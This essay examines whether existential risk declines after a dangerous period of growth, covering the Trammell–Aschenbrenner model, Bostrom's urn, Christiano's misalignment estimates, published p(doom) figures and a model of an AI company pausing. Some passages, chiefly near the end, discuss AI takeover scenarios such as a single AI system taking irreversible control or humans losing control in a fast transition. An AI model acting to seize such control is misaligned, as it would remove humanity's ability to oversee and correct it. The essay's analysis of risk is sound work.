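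Colonies around other stars would be safer, because nothing can reach them faster than light and their inhabitants might have years of warning. Thorstad thinks such colonies are many millennia away. Faster economic growth could lead to an earlier launch, but the settlers still could not travel faster than light, and even the nearest of these stars is more than four light years away. If later growth modes follow one another within months or years, humanity could go through all of them before the first settlers arrive.

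Protective technology could work sooner. Vaccines make people less vulnerable to disease, and better detection could give them time to respond. But some protective technologies are themselves dangerous. People who learned to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it, and Ord thinks this danger outweighs the benefit of developing the technology now.

Artificial intelligence might be the most powerful protection. Bostrom has suggested that it could put civilization under the control of a single agent able to manage existential risks. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many separate questions about artificial intelligence. The omission is large for anyone who expects artificial intelligence to cause the next transition, since that transition might then bring both the greatest danger and the means to end it.

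### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Thorstad thinks the best case for a time of perils is probably an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Pollution has often risen as a country industrialized, then fallen once its people were rich enough to care more about clean air than about further consumption. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk could follow the same curve, and he and Philip Trammell have since revised the model.

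Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone, which faster progress reduces by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. But a temporary acceleration makes no difference if catastrophe is certain in the long run. They acknowledge that this model offers "no reason to believe" that later levels of technology will be safe, so anyone who speeds up progress because of it is relying on what they call "blind hope".

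Adding policy supplies a reason. Let A be the most that people could consume with the available technology. They actually consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production method or paying to detect new diseases. Consumption C and the hazard rate δ are then

C = A·x

δ = d·A^α·x^β

where d is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises risk, and β measures how strongly consuming less lowers it. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people take no precautions, the hazard rate doubles. If people instead keep consumption where it was, x falls by half, which cuts the hazard rate to a quarter of what it would have been. The two effects together halve it.

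How much they give up depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with a number γ. At the best level of safety,

C^(1−γ) = β·δ·v

where v is now the value of civilization's whole future. The left side is the benefit of consuming slightly more, and the right side is the resulting loss from higher risk. When people are poor, the benefit exceeds the loss even if they take no precautions, so they accept the risk that comes with new technology. When γ is greater than 1, the benefit of a given percentage increase in consumption shrinks as people get richer, while the future they could lose becomes more valuable. With γ at 1.5, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the left side. Once v is near its upper limit, the hazard rate has to fall by about half to keep the two sides equal.

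The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the constants so that the hazard rate today is about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rate keeps rising until about 2049, when it reaches nearly 0.2 per cent, and then declines. In the long run it falls by 0.4 per cent of its value each year, while consumption grows by 0.8 per cent. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent.

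This decline in risk is much slower than the one Thorstad says pessimists need. The hazard rate returns to its present level only in the 2150s, and it takes roughly 1,800 years after the peak to fall to 0.01 per cent a century. Survival is still more likely than not because the rate is moderate at its peak and keeps falling afterwards.

In this model, acceleration raises the chance of long-run survival even though it makes the near future more dangerous. A sudden jump to the technology of ten years from now would raise the current hazard rate by 22 per cent, but it would also remove ten years of exposure, so the chance of long-run survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology instead grew ten times faster from now on, as it might after another transition, total exposure would fall by at least nine tenths, and the chance of survival would be at least 96 per cent. People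 who expect a richer future also have more to lose, which encourages caution beforehand. These gains require that policy keep up with the technology and that the transition itself add no risk.

The fall in risk also depends on γ. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is so slow that catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate stops falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 because most economic estimates are above 1. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise concludes that standard models predict a growing preference for safety over growth, and that this seems consistent with the data.

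Thorstad objected that consumption caused the risk in Aschenbrenner's original model, whereas most pessimists fear technologies such as engineered diseases. The revised model addresses this by letting technology raise the hazard rate directly. It still assumes that β is greater than α, so a society can always become safer by spending all the gains from new technology on protection. That assumption might fail if the protective technologies are themselves dangerous, and then even perfect policy cannot prevent catastrophe without driving consumption to zero.

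### When policy falls short

Real governments have weaker reasons to invest in safety than the planner in the model. A country that prevents a global catastrophe pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each country would like the others to pay. Politicians who face elections every few years also have little to gain from protecting people who will live centuries later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the present response to existential risk is far from optimal.

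Their equations give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If the planner counts only a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe, as a country with a fifth of the world's population might, society waits about fifty years longer to take precautions. The hazard rate then peaks at about 0.5 per cent a year instead of nearly 0.2. It eventually falls as fast as it does when the planner counts the whole loss, but from a higher level, and the chance of survival drops from 65 per cent to roughly 25 per cent.

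The damage is worse when policy doesn't respond to technology at all. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of safeguards that improve on a fixed timetable, speeding up dangerous technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. The benefit of acceleration also depends on every technology relevant to safety advancing together. Gaining the ability to engineer viruses sooner, without also getting vaccines sooner, might not bring that benefit. A transition driven by artificial intelligence might be just as uneven, with the fastest progress in programming and mathematics.

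Under this model, slow growth could be dangerous too, so economists who expect growth to fade have no special reason to expect a safe future. If technology grows over time as t^k, then with the simulation's values of α, β and γ, there is a chance of surviving forever only if k is greater than 5. Philippon found that productivity rises by the same amount each year, which would make k equal to 1, or about 1.5 once investment in capital is included. People would then grow rich too slowly to buy enough safety, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

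A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a different objection, that if the current risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, stopping growth now might be better than going through the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would reply that a civilization that stops forever at any positive hazard rate will eventually perish. But stopping could still give people more time. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would last a thousand years on average, while rushing through the peak to reach safety might kill everyone within decades. Someone who cares most about the chance of a very long future should accept a higher near-term risk than someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries.

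### Draws from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares technological development to drawing balls from an urn. Some of the balls may be destructive, and people learn what each one can do only by drawing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the paper as an example of transition risk, the danger of making a change rather than of living with its results.

A transition that brings 1,000 inventions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being fatal, carries a total risk of about 9.5 per cent. The chance of surviving five such transitions is 61 per cent. If each transition brings twice as many inventions as the one before, the five transitions bring 31,000 inventions in total, and the chance of surviving them all is under 5 per cent. Later transitions could therefore be more dangerous than earlier ones even if the risk from each invention stayed the same.

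The risk from each new technology may also change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant percentage rate while the hazard rate has risen, each percentage increase must have become riskier. But some technologies, such as vaccines, make later ones safer, and there may eventually be no new technologies left to discover. People can also restrict a dangerous technology after discovering it, though this is harder if it is cheap to copy or works too quickly for anyone to respond.

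Whether faster drawing raises the total risk depends on ζ, the power of the speed of progress to which the hazard rate is proportional. Without a policy response, acceleration raises the total when ζ is above 1. With the best policy, once people have started to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration raises it only if

ζ > 1 + β/(γ − 1)

which is 5 with the values from the simulation. The threshold is higher because faster progress makes precautions more worthwhile, and one precaution can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for instance, makes every virus laboratory in a city less dangerous. But each laboratory still needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their model overstates how much safety work can be shared.

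Faster progress reduces total state risk but may increase transition risk, so an intermediate speed can be safest. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at today's speed, passing through the next range of technology adds 0.1 to the total hazard through state risk and 0.1 through transition risk. Doubling the speed halves the state part and doubles the transition part, for a total of 0.25 instead of 0.2. Halving the speed also gives 0.25, so today's speed is the safest. Doubling the speed would be safer if the state part were 0.4, and halving it would be safer if the state part were 0.025.

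In the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, takes this to mean that slowing down usually makes civilization's failure more likely. That doesn't follow, because a positive growth rate can still be lower than today's, and a temporary pause is not permanent stagnation.

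### Later risks and later civilizations

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan in December 2021, Christiano estimated that the risk of failing to align artificial intelligence, meaning to make it try to do what people want, reduces the expected value of the future by 10 or 20 per cent. This figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed completely, he thought the loss would be close to 100 per cent.

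Christiano added that "you can't have that many 20% hits" before no potential is left. Someone who expects humanity to keep most of its potential cannot consistently expect many later transitions to each destroy as much of it as this one. But this is no reason to think later transitions will be safer, since humanity might lose most of its potential. He thought that misalignment accounted for only a minority of the ways the future would fall short.

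He treated later risks differently because someone else would have to deal with them. He expected the world to speed up until changes that now take decades took a few years and then a few months. Many dangers might therefore arrive within a few years, but artificial systems that think much faster than people would do the equivalent of generations of work in that time. By then they would be doing most of the research, governing and fighting, so later dangers would be problems for what he called "the civilization that we become".

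Such a civilization might manage risk better, because it would have more knowledge and more time to think between changes. But it might have the same trouble people have getting rivals to cooperate. Christiano's example was a nuclear war fought after many machine generations, which to a human observer would look like a disaster caused by artificial intelligence within a few years of its arrival.

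He asked whether people should count a nuclear war as a risk of the industrial revolution, and thought it was reasonable to do so. A later war can be counted as part of a transition's risk or as a separate risk, provided the method is consistent. Suppose the next transition carries a 20 per cent risk, which includes a 10 per cent risk of a later war if humanity survives the transition itself. The transition alone then carries a risk of about 11 per cent, and the chance of surviving both is 0.89 × 0.90, or 80 per cent. Counting the war in the 20 per cent and again separately would wrongly give 72 per cent.

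The first machines able to transform the economy may not yet be good enough to help with the dangers they create, in which case people would have to handle those dangers largely by themselves. Christiano also worried that people's values might change for the worse during this period. Afterwards, nobody outside the new society would be able to notice the mistake and try again.

### Estimates for the next transition

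Published estimates of the risk differ in size and in what they measure. Growiec and Prettner (2025) collected most of those below from interviews, a forecasting website and earlier books for *The Economics of p(doom)*. "P(doom)" usually means the probability of human extinction this century, though people who quote a figure often mean other disasters too.

| Source | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
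| Participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk | 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 1 in 6, about 10 points of it from artificial intelligence |
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | February 2025 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 9% (mean), about 8 points of it from artificial intelligence |
| Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, heads of AI companies | Collected by March 2025 | p(doom) | About 10–25% |
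| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Collected by March 2025 | p(doom) | About 50% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Collected by March 2025 | p(doom) | 0% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | Collected by March 2025 | p(doom) | Almost 100% |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | 2026 | Loss of human control during a full-speed transition | 75% |

None of these figures comes from a representative sample of experts. The Metaculus average may be too low, because nobody would be left to penalise forecasters who wrongly predicted survival. Growiec and Prettner also list Christiano at about 50 per cent, which is a probability of disaster. His 2021 figure of 10 to 20 per cent is not directly comparable, because it is the expected share of the future's value that misalignment would destroy.

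The estimates also rest on different assumptions about whether anyone slows down. The 75 per cent estimate is for a transition at full speed, which takes a year and a half to go from machines that can do all software engineering to machines that outperform the best experts at nearly every mental task. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) uses this figure to model an AI company that can pause. The company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then develops its systems along the same path as before, up to a year later. The risk falls to 8 per cent if safety research is just productive enough for the company to meet both the deadline and a monthly limit on risk.

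Gan assumes that safety knowledge gained from weaker systems still protects people from stronger ones. Under that assumption, risk can fall from one step to the next even though each new system is more dangerous by itself. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk, so the 8 per cent is what would be possible if the research worked well. If its lessons stopped applying to more advanced systems, researchers would have to repeat much of the work at each step.

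### What the disagreement turns on

The best reason to expect risk to fall is that regulation may respond to danger. Whether it responds in time may depend more on how long the transition lasts than on how much people care. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a society has decades to notice a rising hazard and give up consumption to reduce it. If the next transition took two years, a government that needed five years to pass and enforce a law would have no effect on it, however rich its citizens were. Automated research could speed up the design of safeguards, but people would still have to agree to use them.

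Even effective safeguards would have to last. Suppose the risk fell to 0.01 per cent a century, but each century there was a 5 per cent chance that the safeguards would collapse and the risk would return permanently to 20 per cent. Humanity could then expect about twenty safe centuries followed by four dangerous ones, instead of the roughly 10,000 it could expect with permanent safeguards. Lowering the 0.01 per cent risk further would achieve almost nothing compared with making the safeguards more durable. A treaty or a wise government could fail in this way. Settlements many light years apart would be harder to undo, though they would probably come too late for the next transition.

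If machines do not share human aims, people may never face a later transition. Growiec and Prettner expect that one artificial system would probably end up in control and that people could not reverse this. If its aims conflicted with human aims, humanity would lose most of its prospects in that transition, and the system's later success or failure would hardly change the outcome for people. If it shared human aims, it could settle conflicts that human governments cannot and would have good reason to keep later risks low. Someone who expects this kind of control should therefore put most of the cumulative risk in the next transition, but there is much more reason to worry about later ones if power remains divided among many people and machines.
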